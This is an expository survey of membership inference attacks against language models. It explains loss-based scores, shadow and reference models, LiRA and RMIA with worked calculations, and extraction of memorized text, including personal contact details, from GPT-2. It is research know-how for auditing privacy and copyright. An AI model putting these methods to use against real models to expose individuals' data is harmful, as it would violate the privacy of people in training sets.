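# Membership inference against language models in pre-training, fine-tuning and prompting

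## What membership inference asks of a language model

Membership inference tries to determine, from a trained model's behaviour, whether a particular text was in the data used to build it. The attacker has the text and can query the model but cannot see the data. Texts that were in the data are called members, and all others are non-members. The procedure is usually called an attack even when an auditor or the model's own developer carries it out. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (Wu and Cao, 2025) traces the idea to genomics, where Homer and colleagues showed that an outsider could infer from published genomic statistics whether a specific person's genome had been used to compute them.

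Membership inference starts from a text the attacker already has and returns only a yes or a no on whether the model trained on it. Extraction is a different attack, in which someone gets the model to output its training text. Models do not memorize everything they train on, so a passage that nobody can extract may still have been in the training data, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out.

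Merely confirming that someone's data was used in training can do harm. JetBrains' *Our Research on Membership Inference Attacks and Preventing Privacy Leaks* describes a stranger who can only query a chatbot and wants to know whether a certain patient, employee or customer appears in its training data. If a hospital trained the chatbot on its cancer patients' records, confirming that a person is in the data reveals a diagnosis, even though the stranger has copied none of the records. Developers filter out only some personal data. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent large model, describes a step that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders and leaves the surrounding text intact. Its developers apply this step to the text they collected themselves but use public datasets as released.

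Writers and publishers want to show that a developer used their work without permission, and the lawsuits over training data include *New York Times v. OpenAI* and *Doe v. GitHub*. Researchers want to know whether a benchmark, a public set of test questions, leaked into training, because a high score may then reflect memory more than ability. *Pretraining Data Exposure in Large Language Models* (Tong, Sun and Nguyen, 2026) treats this contamination as membership inference on a whole dataset and measures it by the share of test items that were in the training data.

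### From token probabilities to loss and perplexity

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the training text. Most attacks look for traces of this adjustment.

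If each word in the sentence "The patient left early" is one token, a model might give "The" a probability of 0.10 at the start, "patient" 0.02 after "The", "left" 0.05 after "The patient", and "early" 0.20 after the other three words. Multiplying these gives the sentence a probability of 0.00002. For a long text, the product becomes too small to compute with reliably, so practitioners add logarithms instead. The negative natural logarithms here are 2.30, 3.91, 3.00 and 1.61. Their average, 2.70, is the model's loss on the sentence. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, about 15 here, and JetBrains interprets it as roughly the number of likely options for each next token.

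A low loss hints at membership, since training lowers the loss on members, but loss depends mostly on how ordinary the text is. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, re-ran one official training stage of a model with a billion weights, adding documents chosen by coin flip. A single exposure raised a document's average log-probability by about 0.022 per token, compared with a similar document that the coin flip had left out. A shift of that size would lower the loss on "The patient left early" from 2.70 to 2.68. Replacing "early" with a word one tenth as probable would raise it by 0.58, about 26 times as much.

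### How data gets into a model

The correction may not be small for all data, because developers use data in very different quantities and repeat some of it far more than the rest. The Allen Institute for AI releases the complete training data of its OLMo models, so these quantities can be counted. The pre-training and mid-training figures here come from *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), and the counts for example answers and preference pairs come from *mSFT* (2026), a study of fine-tuning mixtures.

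| Way in | Typical amount | Passes over the data | Where it ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (OLMo 2) | 3.9 to 6.1 trillion tokens | about one | weights |
| Mid-training (OLMo 2) | 50 to 300 billion tokens a run | one to four, depending on the source | weights |
| Post-training on example answers (OLMo 2) | about 870,000 to 940,000 examples | two | weights |
| Post-training on preferences (OLMo 2) | about 370,000 pairs of answers | one | weights |
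| Fine-tuning by a later user | often thousands of examples | several | weights, or small added matrices |
| Prompt | a handful of examples | no training; the model reads them at each query | context only |

Pre-training is the first and largest run, mostly on web text. The OLMo 2 volumes are no longer large, since A.X K2 trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens and the model in *Motif 3* (2026) on 12.5 trillion. "About one pass" is also a loose description. The OLMo 2 pre-training mix holds 3.9 trillion tokens, but the version with 32 billion weights trained on 6.06 trillion in this stage, so it saw much of the mix more than once. For its successor, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, repeated text on purpose. They first removed duplicates from their web pages and then included the best-rated pages up to seven times.

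Mid-training is a shorter phase on selected, high-quality data, during which the developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, towards zero. Some sources are repeated more than others. In the largest OLMo 2 mid-training mix, Walsh and colleagues used Wikipedia, question-and-answer posts and mathematics four times, but included only about a fifth of the filtered web text. Wikipedia was also in the pre-training data, so a Wikipedia page can be a member of both datasets.

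Post-training turns the pre-trained model into an assistant. Developers train it on example answers, then on pairs of answers in which one is preferable, and often by reinforcement learning, where the model attempts problems and a program rewards correct solutions. In reinforcement learning, the data supply the problem but the model writes most of the text, so it is less clear what counts as a "member". Post-training uses far less data than pre-training. For Olmo 3, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 45 billion tokens of post-training data against 5.93 trillion in pre-training, under one per cent.

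Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small dataset, usually for several passes, as when a company or hospital adapts a model to its own records. It may change all the weights, or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. In *Beyond Data Privacy*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the greater success of attacks on fine-tuned models to the combination of little data and repeated passes.

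Data can also reach a model without any training. In in-context learning, an operator puts a few worked examples, called demonstrations, into the prompt before the user's question, and the model imitates them. Some systems instead insert documents fetched from a private database. The weights don't change, so the model keeps none of this data once the prompt is gone. Du and colleagues argue that when there are only a few demonstrations, each strongly affects the output, which makes attacks on prompts very effective. In this setting, a member is a text in the prompt.

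### The membership game

Researchers state the problem as a game. In the version used in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), a challenger samples a training set from a data source and trains a model M on it. The challenger then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker an example from the training set or a fresh one from the same source. The attacker may query the model and must say which kind of example it received.

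In practice an attack computes a score s(x; M) for the candidate text x, and the attacker picks a threshold λ:

- if s(x; M) ≥ λ, call x a member;
- otherwise, call x a non-member.

The simplest score is the negative loss, so texts the model predicts well score high. Other scores subtract the same text's score under a reference model, a second model used to estimate how likely the text would be without the training being tested.

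The fresh example has to come from the same source as the training set. If members came from Wikipedia articles of 2016 and non-members from articles of 2023, an attack could separate them by dates and names, even if it detected nothing about training. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes non-members from held-out portions of the datasets behind OLMo 2, or from parts of the original collections that its developers left unused. Banaei and colleagues go further by pairing documents of similar length, subject and difficulty, and choosing at random which of each pair enters training.

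### Grading an attack

Lowering the threshold catches more members, which raises the true-positive rate, but it also flags more non-members, which raises the false-positive rate. The usual summary over all thresholds is the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a random member scores above a random non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.0.

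Average accuracy can hide whether an attack reliably identifies anyone. Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a threat to anyone. They also tested the plain loss attack on an image classifier. It was right 60% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it should have identified as members most reliably. Its advantage over guessing came almost entirely from recognizing non-members. They concluded that researchers should report the true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%.

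How low depends on how rare members are. Imagine 10,000 candidate texts of which 100 are members, and an attack that catches half the members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 50 members and, out of 9,900 non-members, 99 texts that the model never trained on. Two accusations in three are false. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% the same 50 hits come with about 10 false ones, and five accusations in six are right. In general, if a fraction π of the candidates are members, the share of flagged texts that really are members is

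precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR),

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates.

Real attacks on text that a model saw once do much worse than the imaginary one. Banaei and colleagues let their attack use a twin model trained on the same data except for the substituted documents. Even with this advantage, which no outsider has, the attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, though its AUC was 0.767. At those rates, if half of the candidates are members, 79% of the flagged texts are members. That figure drops to 17% if 5% of candidates are members, and to 0.8% if 0.2% are, which is close to the share of training slots the experimenters had replaced. When an investigator searches a large archive for the few documents a developer used, the share of members is closer to 0.2% than to half.

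Membership inference is harder to use in court, where a claimant has to show that the attack's false-positive rate is low, not merely assume it. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that nobody can do this for a commercial model. The relevant rate is how often the attack would flag this text if the developer had trained without it. Measuring that means retraining the model without the text, and an outsider has neither the training set nor the money. Testing the attack on texts written after the model's training ended does not measure this rate, since newer texts differ in other ways. A high AUC on a benchmark is therefore weak evidence against a particular defendant. Zhang, Das and colleagues do accept proofs based on random strings that an owner planted before publication, on watermarks, and on extraction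 of long passages.

### What the attacker can see

Some attackers see only the text that a model writes. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes an attack for this setting. The attacker gives the model the opening of a document, samples several continuations, and measures how closely their wording matches the document's real continuation. The attacker expects closer matches for members.

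Most attacks need the probabilities of individual tokens, from which the attacker can compute loss and perplexity. The attacker can get these probabilities from an API that reports them or by running a model whose weights are public. With the weights, the attacker can also inspect the model's internal activations and its gradients, the directions in which training on a text would move the weights.

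Papers use the usual labels for these levels inconsistently. Shi and colleagues call access to token probabilities but not weights "grey-box". Wu and Cao include loss in "black-box" access and reserve "grey-box" for an attacker who also has some of the training data. Their "white-box" attacker has all the training data and so, as they note, has nothing left to infer.

The attacker's other information can matter as much as the model itself. In the experiment with the twin model, Banaei and colleagues found that detection at a 1% false-positive rate rose from 3.8% to 16.5% when the attacker knew each document's domain and had non-members from that domain to set a separate threshold. An attacker may also test a collection instead of a single document. Weak evidence adds up over many texts, so a publisher asking about a whole archive has an easier task than a patient asking about one record.

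### What counts as a member when texts overlap

Real text is full of quotations, reposts, boilerplate and revised editions, so a definition of membership has to specify when two passages count as the same. Tong and colleagues define x as a member if the training data contain some x′ that a matching rule accepts as equivalent, which means the same text can be a member under one rule and not under another.

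A common rule counts a text as a member of the training data if the two share an n-gram, a run of n consecutive tokens. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested how well this rule captures what a model has learned. They trained a model and collected 50-token sequences that it completed word for word when given the first 25 tokens. Then they deleted every exact occurrence of those sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and shorter fragments had survived the deletion, and some sequences, such as counting, were predictable without any copy. When partial matches were deleted too, the share fell to about 1%. Liu and colleagues also showed that the rule can be abused. By fine-tuning on specially constructed fragments, they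 taught a model to reproduce a text that shared no run of the chosen length with its data.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* instead counts a sequence as a member if a near-verbatim copy of it was in the training data. Experimenters who need actual non-members use practical cut-offs, which differ between studies. Shi and colleagues accept a text as a non-member if fewer than 20% of its 13-grams occur in the training data. Banaei and colleagues discarded any intended non-member that shared a run of 40 or more words with the training data. A thousand-word article containing one 50-word quotation from a training document would pass the first test, with an overlap of about 4%, but fail the second.

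The choice of rule for non-members affects every error rate. Under a loose rule, some of the texts that an attack "wrongly" flags contain wording the model did train on, so the attack looks worse than it is. A very strict rule leaves only unusual texts as non-members, and an attack may tell them apart from members just because they are unusual. Publication also makes the distinction less clear, because other people quote and summarize an article once it is out. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model can pick up the article's content from those quotes and summaries without training on the article itself.

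## First attacks and the problem of easy text, 2017–2022

The first membership inference attacks on machine-learning models targeted classifiers, which sort a record into one of several categories and return a probability for each. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, wanted to recognize members from the pattern of these probabilities. An outsider has no examples to learn the pattern from, because only the target's owner knows which records it trained on. They therefore built imitations of the target whose training data they did know, and called them shadow models. Later papers mostly call them reference models. The method has four steps:

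1. Collect or invent records that resemble the target's training data.
2. Train several shadow models on random portions of these records, with the same algorithm or commercial service that produced the target.
3. Query each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it never saw, and label the outputs "in" or "out".
4. Train a classifier on the labelled outputs, then apply it to the target's output for the record in question.

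Google and Amazon both offered to train a model on a customer's data, and Google hid all details of the trained model. Shokri and colleagues gave each service 10,000 shopping records and used 20 shadow models. Half of their test records were members. In the median category, 94% of the records they flagged as members on Google's model were members, compared with 74% on Amazon's. They also tried the attack without real data, by searching for made-up records that the target classified confidently, and reached 90% against Google's model.

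Many of these targets had overfitted, meaning that they did much better on their training data than on fresh data. One model that Google's service trained on location records classified every training record correctly but only 66% of new ones. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, proved that overfitting alone is enough for an attack, and that the attack needs no shadow models. Suppose the loss never exceeds some number B. The attacker computes the target's loss on a record and answers "non-member" with a probability equal to that loss divided by B. Members have lower losses on average, so they get this answer less often, and

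TPR − FPR = (mean loss on fresh data − mean loss on training data) / B.

The difference in brackets is the generalization gap. If a classifier labels all its training records and 90% of new ones correctly, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the attack's true-positive rate exceeds its false-positive rate by 10 percentage points. The loss attack usually just applies a threshold to the loss. In one set of experiments, a simple attack of this kind did almost as well as shadow models while using far less computation.

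Yeom and colleagues showed that a model with almost no generalization gap can still leak membership. They designed a training algorithm that uses a secret key to derive extra records from each member and trains on those as well. Anyone with the key can query the finished model for the extra records and recover membership almost perfectly, although the gap barely grows. No honest developer would train a model this way, but the construction shows that a small average gap can hide large effects on particular inputs.

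They also proved that the difference between the two rates is at most e^ε − 1 for a model trained with differential privacy, a method that uses a number ε to limit how much any one record can change the result. This bound is 10.5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, but when ε is above about 0.7 it exceeds 100 points, which is already the largest difference possible.

### The first audits of text models

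Song and Shmatikov (2018), in *Auditing Data Provenance in Text-Generation Models*, extended the use of shadow models to text. They tested whether a model had trained on a particular person's writing, rather than on a particular text. They attacked a next-word predictor trained on Reddit comments, a translator trained on TED talks and a dialogue generator trained on film scripts. All three were small recurrent networks, which transformers have since replaced. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) credits Song and Shmatikov, who trained ten reference models, as the first to use such models to test a language model's privacy.

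Their auditor sees only the order in which the model ranks its guesses for the next word, not their probabilities. It records the model's rank for each word in the person's texts and collects the ranks in a histogram. A classifier trained on histograms from the ten shadow models then decides whether the person was in the training data. With 300 people in the training set and the full ranking visible, the classifier made no mistakes on any of the three models.

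The Reddit model did not overfit in the usual sense. It predicted 18.4% of the words correctly in its training data and 20.6% in new comments. Song and Shmatikov traced the signal to rare words. For the most frequent fifth of the vocabulary, the model's probabilities were almost identical on training text and unseen text. Those words made up about 87% of the Reddit data, so they dominated the average loss and obscured the difference on rarer words, which the model ranked much higher in sentences it had trained on. When the auditor chose the sentences in which a person used the rarest words, a single query was enough for an AUC between 0.8 and 0.9.

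The audit weakened as the training set grew. With 4,000 Reddit users the AUC was still around 0.9, but more than a fifth of the people it flagged were not in the data, and results were clearly worse at 10,000. The audit also relied on words far down the model's ranking, and the AUC fell to 0.65 when only the Reddit model's top 50 words were available. Differentially private training with ε of about 4.1 made the audit no better than guessing, even though Yeom and colleagues' limit guarantees nothing at that value. The private model was less accurate, predicting 15% of words correctly after training on 5,000 users, while an ordinary model reached 20% with only 100.

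### Easy text and the search through GPT-2

Common words are one example of a wider problem with raw loss, which depends mostly on how ordinary a text is. A single loss threshold therefore flags predictable text, such as the polite closing of a letter, and misses unusual members.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) encountered this problem in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, while looking for memorized text in GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion weights. OpenAI had trained it for about 12 passes over 40 gigabytes of web pages, and its training loss was only about 10% below its loss on fresh text. They had GPT-2 write 200,000 samples and inspected the ones with the lowest perplexity, which amounts to a loss attack on the model's own output. They found the MIT software licence and the user guidelines of a streaming site, which had probably appeared many times in the training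 data. Most of the false alarms repeated one phrase over and over.

Their remedy was to look for text that GPT-2 predicted unexpectedly well by comparison with a second measure of how predictable the text was. They tried three kinds of comparison:

- **Compression.** The program zlib shortens text mainly by exploiting repetition. They divided the logarithm of GPT-2's perplexity by the text's compressed length. Suppose two samples both have a loss of 1.0, but one repeats a phrase and shrinks to 400 bits, while the other is a block of contact details that takes 1,600. The second has a ratio one quarter as large, which makes it the better candidate.
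- **A smaller model.** OpenAI had trained smaller versions of GPT-2 on the same data, and these have less room to memorize. Fluent, ordinary text is easy for both sizes. A rare string that only the large version predicts well is more likely to be memorized.
- **Lowercased text.** They compared GPT-2's perplexity on a sample with its perplexity on the same sample in lower case. Memorized headlines and error logs depend on their exact capitals, so the perplexity changes sharply.

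They also scored samples by their lowest perplexity over any 50 consecutive tokens, to catch a memorized passage inside unfamiliar text. They generated samples in three ways: from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt with extra randomness over the first 20 tokens, and from the first few words of web pages. For each combination of sampling method and score, they checked 100 high-ranking samples by searching the web, and OpenAI then compared the samples with the training data. The table gives the number confirmed out of 100.

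| Score | Empty prompt | Extra randomness at the start | Web-page openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity alone | 9 | 3 | 39 |
| Compared with the small GPT-2 | 41 | 42 | 58 |
| Compared with the medium GPT-2 | 38 | 33 | 45 |
| Compared with zlib | 59 | 46 | 67 |
| Lowest 50-token window | 33 | 28 | 58 |
| Compared with lowercased text | 53 | 22 | 60 |

They confirmed 604 distinct memorized texts among 1,800 candidates, or 33.5%. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them belonging to private people. Comparison with zlib had the best hit rate but mostly turned up widely copied text, and only one of its finds was a random-looking string such as an identifier. Comparison with the small and medium models turned up 13 and 10 such strings, respectively.

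These hit rates measure each score's precision among its top candidates, not how many memorized texts it missed, and they cover only text that GPT-2 happened to generate. Four people checked the candidates by hand, which also limited the total. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) later reported that an automated search found 165,628 distinct memorized 50-token sequences from the same model. The two counts use different units, since one 256-token sample can contain up to 207 overlapping 50-token sequences.

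### A separate standard for each text

Researchers working on classifiers had already reached a similar correction in a different way. In *White-box vs Black-box*, Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) derived the best possible attack under some assumptions about how training distributes a model's weights. This attack depends only on the loss, so an attacker who can read the weights has no advantage over one who can only compute the loss. In practice, they gave each example its own threshold, roughly halfway between its average loss under reference models trained on it and its average loss under reference models not trained on it.

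In *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks*, Watson, Guo and colleagues (2021) used a version that takes less computation because it needs only reference models trained without the example. They subtract the average score in those models from the score in the target. If a licence text has a loss of 0.5 in both, the difference is zero and the text no longer looks like a member. An unusual text with a loss of 3.0 in the reference models and 2.85 in the target now stands out by 0.15. This cut false positives considerably but creates some new ones. According to *Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024), subtraction sharply raises the scores of some non-members whose original losses were medium or high.

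### The likelihood ratio attack

A difference of 0.15 means a lot if a text's loss hardly varies from one training run to the next, and little if it routinely varies by 0.3. Carlini and colleagues took this variation into account in the likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, the main contribution of *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. They start from two hypotheses: the developer trained the target on a dataset containing x, or on one without it. By a standard theorem in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best test at any fixed false-positive rate uses the ratio

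Λ = p(model | trained with x) / p(model | trained without x).

Nobody can compute the probability of an entire set of weights. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with a single number, its loss on x, and estimate how that number behaves by experiment:

1. Draw many random training sets, half of them containing x, and train a reference model on each.
2. Record every reference model's loss on x.
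3. Fit one normal distribution to the losses of the models that trained on x, with mean μ_in and standard deviation σ_in, and another to the rest, with μ_out and σ_out.
4. Measure the target's loss on x and divide the density of the first distribution at that value by the density of the second.

Suppose the mean losses are 2.8 with x and 3.0 without it, the standard deviation is 0.1 in both groups, and the target's loss is 2.85. This is half a standard deviation above the first mean and one and a half below the second. The density of a normal distribution z standard deviations from its mean is proportional to exp(−z²/2), so

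Λ = exp(−0.5²/2) / exp(−1.5²/2) = 0.882 / 0.325 ≈ 2.7.

A loss of 2.85 is therefore about 2.7 times as probable if the target trained on x as if it did not. If half of all candidates are members, this loss raises the probability that x is a member from 50% to 73%. If only one in a hundred is a member, the probability rises from 1% to just under 3%. With standard deviations of 0.3 instead of 0.1, the same losses would give a ratio of only 1.1. The assumed shift of 0.2 is also large for text that a model reads once. Banaei and colleagues measured a shift of 0.022 for a single exposure, which would give a ratio of about 1.4 with standard deviations of 0.1.

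For classifiers, the raw loss does not follow a normal distribution, so Carlini and colleagues first converted the probability p of the correct label to log(p / (1 − p)). Hayes and colleagues later ran LiRA on language models with up to a billion weights. They compared several measures and chose the raw loss.

The version above is called "online" because the attacker needs reference models trained on x and must train new ones for each new candidate. In the "offline" version, which takes less computation, the attacker trains all the reference models without x and estimates how unusual the target's loss would be for a non-member. In the example, about 7% of models trained without x would have a loss of 2.85 or lower.

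Carlini and colleagues tested LiRA with 256 reference models on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 8.4% of members, while the loss attack identified practically none. The gain was smaller on text, where they trained a small GPT-2 for 20 passes over half a million sentences from Wikipedia, far more repetition than in ordinary pre-training. At the same false-positive rate, LiRA identified 1.4% of members, compared with 1.1% for Watson and colleagues' method and 0.1% for the loss attack, which is no better than guessing. Most of the improvement on this dataset came from judging each sentence against its own baseline rather than from modelling the spread.

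The experiments also showed that overfitting only partly predicts risk. More overfitted image models were generally easier to attack, but LiRA identified a hundred times as many members in some models as in others with the same gap between training and test accuracy. However, *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA's success closely follows another measure of overfitting, the ratio of test loss to training loss, and proposes that ratio as an easily computed warning sign.

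### RMIA and the cost of reference models

LiRA needs many reference models because it estimates a mean and a spread for every example. With fewer than 64 models, Carlini and colleagues got better results by using one spread for all examples. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA), which is designed to work with one or two reference models. It compensates for having fewer models by comparing x with many other examples z from the same population.

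The attacker first divides the probability that the target gives x by the average probability that models in general would give it. That average should cover models trained with x and models trained without it. When only models trained without x are available, Zarifzadeh and colleagues estimate the average probability from models trained with x as aq + (1 − a), where q is the average from the available models and a is a setting between 0 and 1. The attacker then computes a similar ratio for each z. The score of x is the share of these z for which the ratio for x is at least γ times the ratio for z, where γ is usually close to 1.

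Suppose q is 0.30 and a is 0.5. The estimate for models trained with x is 0.65, and the overall average is 0.475. If the target gives x a probability of 0.76, the ratio is 1.6. If four comparison examples have ratios of 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.7, then x has a higher ratio than three of them and scores 0.75 at γ = 1. A real attack uses hundreds or thousands of comparison examples, so the attacker can tell whether 1.6 is unusually high for this target, which isn't possible with only a single reference model.

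On CIFAR-10 with one reference model, RMIA reached an AUC of 0.686. LiRA reached 0.532, worse than the 0.582 of a loss threshold that uses no reference model. With 254 reference models, half of them trained on the example, the two were almost level at 0.723 and 0.720. RMIA's advantage is therefore mainly that it needs fewer reference models. Extra models still help it at the low false-positive rates that matter most. At a rate of 0.01%, it caught 1.2% of members with one reference model and 4.2% with 127.

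The comparison between LiRA and RMIA is less settled than these figures suggest. Carlini and colleagues had found the offline version of LiRA only slightly weaker than the online one, but Zarifzadeh and colleagues, like other groups, got much weaker results from the offline version when they used the original code. They also tested RMIA on images and tables, not on text. Hayes and colleagues compared the two attacks on pre-trained language models and found LiRA more effective.

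The compute that both methods need depends on how much it takes to train the target once. Carlini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in six minutes, so 256 of them can be trained in about a day on one machine. The largest OLMo 2 model was pre-trained on 6.06 trillion tokens. Training 256 reference models the same way would mean processing more than 1,500 trillion tokens, and even the single reference model that RMIA needs would take as much compute as the target did. An attacker would also need data similar to the target's training data. When Carlini and colleagues trained their reference models on images from a different source, LiRA identified fewer members at low false-positive rates.

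Using an existing model as the reference avoids the need to train one, as in the comparison with smaller versions of GPT-2. But the existing model may have been trained on the text being tested, in which case its loss no longer shows how well a model predicts that text without having trained on it. Hayes and colleagues describe how, for several years, researchers made one of two compromises. Some used weaker scores that need no reference model, which often did no better than guessing. Others ran the strong attacks only on small models and small datasets, and their findings did not reliably carry over to large ones.

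## Repeated text and larger models, 2021–2022

The software licence and site rules that the 2020 attack extracted from GPT-2 had probably appeared many times in its training data. Three studies in 2021 and 2022 measured how much such repetition contributes to memorization and how the effect depends on model size. They mostly measured extraction, so their results are only indirect evidence about membership inference.

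### Why a second copy should help

Each training step computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of texts and moves the weights a short way against it. In plain gradient descent, a step on a single text x lowers the loss on x by about η · ‖g(x)‖² and the loss on another text y by about η · g(x)·g(y), where η is the learning rate and g(x) and g(y) are the gradients of the loss on x and y.

A second copy of x pushes the weights in nearly the same direction as the first, which raises the probability of the same tokens. The push gets smaller as the model learns the text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p, which is 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.10 at p = 0.90. Each copy of a predictable text therefore raises its probability only slightly.

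Between copies of x, the model trains on a lot of other text. If a passage y resembles x, their gradients point in similar directions and training on y also lowers the loss on x. If the two are unrelated, the product g(x)·g(y) is close to zero and may be negative, and over billions of tokens these small changes wear away what the model learned specifically from x. Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, found that image, speech and language models all become less vulnerable to privacy attacks on examples they have not seen recently. In experiments with *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, the probability of passages inserted 256 times rose while the copies kept arriving, peaked after the last one, and then fell.

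Forgetting is easy to miss in a finished model. In the coin-flip experiment with OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues scored each inserted document at checkpoints saved every 1,000 updates. The effect of a document's single copy spiked and then decayed, with only 21% of the peak surviving for the earliest insertions, compared with 82% for the latest. Early and late documents were still about equally detectable at the end of training, so the early spikes must have been several times higher. The learning rate was also higher early in training, but the data mixture changed over the run too, and Banaei and colleagues could not separate the two causes.

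### Duplicates in standard datasets

Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used two tools to measure repetition in four public datasets in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. One builds a sorted index of the whole dataset and finds every run of 50 tokens that occurs more than once. The other looks for pairs of documents that share most of their five-token runs and differ by few edits.

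| Dataset | Contents | Documents with a near-duplicate | Tokens in a repeated 50-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | web pages | 3.04% | 7.18% |
| RealNews | news articles | 13.63% | 19.4% |
| LM1B | single sentences from news | 4.86% | 0.76% |
| Wiki-40B (English) | Wikipedia | 0.39% | 2.76% |

The developers of C4 and RealNews had already tried to remove duplicates. C4 still contained one 61-word sentence about wedding designs 61,036 times.

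Lee and colleagues then trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on C4 and two more on deduplicated versions of it, and generated 100,000 samples from each without a prompt. After one pass over the data, 1.9% of the tokens from the first model belonged to a 50-token run copied from its training data, compared with 0.19% and 0.14% for the other two. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting other text.

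### Generating copies and recognizing them

In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) studied how the number of copies of a sequence in the training data affects the two stages of the GPT-2 attack, generation and detection. They used models with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights and counted how often each 100-character training sequence appeared in the output. Sequences with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as those with one. If a model reproduced its training data at random, they would appear only ten times as often.

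A thousandfold increase in copying requires only a modest drop in loss per token, because the probability of a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A hundred characters make roughly 25 to 40 tokens, so a drop of 0.2 to 0.3 per token is enough. Repetition can therefore make a model much more likely to copy a text while changing the loss by less than it ordinarily varies between texts.

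For the second stage, Kandpal and colleagues used sequences generated by a 345-million-weight model. Some were copies of training text, grouped by duplication count, and 25,000 were new. They applied the zlib, lowercase and reference-model scores from the GPT-2 attack. All three had an AUC close to 0.5 for text with one copy in the training data, while the AUC reached 0.90 for heavily repeated text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the reference-model score identified 10% of the single-copy sequences and up to 60% of the heavily repeated ones. The 10% is a hundred times the false-positive rate, so the score did much better than chance on its most confident guesses, even though single-copy performance was near chance when averaged over all thresholds. Kandpal and colleagues estimated that only about one generated span in a thousand was a copy. Even if an attack identified 60% of copies at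 the same false-positive rate, about five of every eight spans it flagged would therefore be new text.

The members in this test were texts that the model had reproduced, which is rare for text that appears only once in the training data. The non-members were the model's own writing, to which it assigns high probability. The results do not measure the success rate for an arbitrary document that an attacker wants to test.

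Kandpal and colleagues also compared two of the models that Lee and colleagues had trained. In a million samples, the model trained on ordinary C4 reproduced 1,427,212 distinct 400-character training sequences, and the one trained on deduplicated C4 reproduced 68,090. Deduplication lowered the AUC of the zlib score from 0.76 to 0.67 and that of the lowercase score from 0.86 to 0.68. The AUC of the reference-model score, the best of the three, fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. The two models reproduced different sequences, and Kandpal and colleagues suspected that the few that a deduplicated model reproduces are unusual and so easier to spot.

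### Size, repetition and prompt length

Attacks that rely on a model happening to produce memorized text find only part of it. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) instead prompted models with the openings of training sequences. They counted a sequence as extractable if the model produced the next 50 tokens exactly when taking the most probable token at every step. They mainly tested four GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 6 billion weights, trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte public dataset. They drew about 500,000 sequences, balanced by length and number of copies, so repeated text was heavily over-represented.

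The share of sequences that could be extracted rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, of the number of copies in the training data, and of prompt length. A tenfold increase in model size raised the share by 19 percentage points. For the 6-billion-weight model, lengthening the prompt from 50 to 450 tokens raised it from 33% to 65%.

To test whether larger models complete more sequences just because they are better at guessing, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different web text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the sequences, mostly number series and stock phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. GPT-2's rate also did not rise with model size, so the rise in GPT-Neo's rate came from memorization.

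The test is strict because it requires an exact match. In *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) give an example from *The Great Gatsby* where a model's most probable continuation differs from the book only in ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. This continuation would fail the test, even though the model has a 14% chance of producing the exact text when it samples from its 40 most probable tokens.

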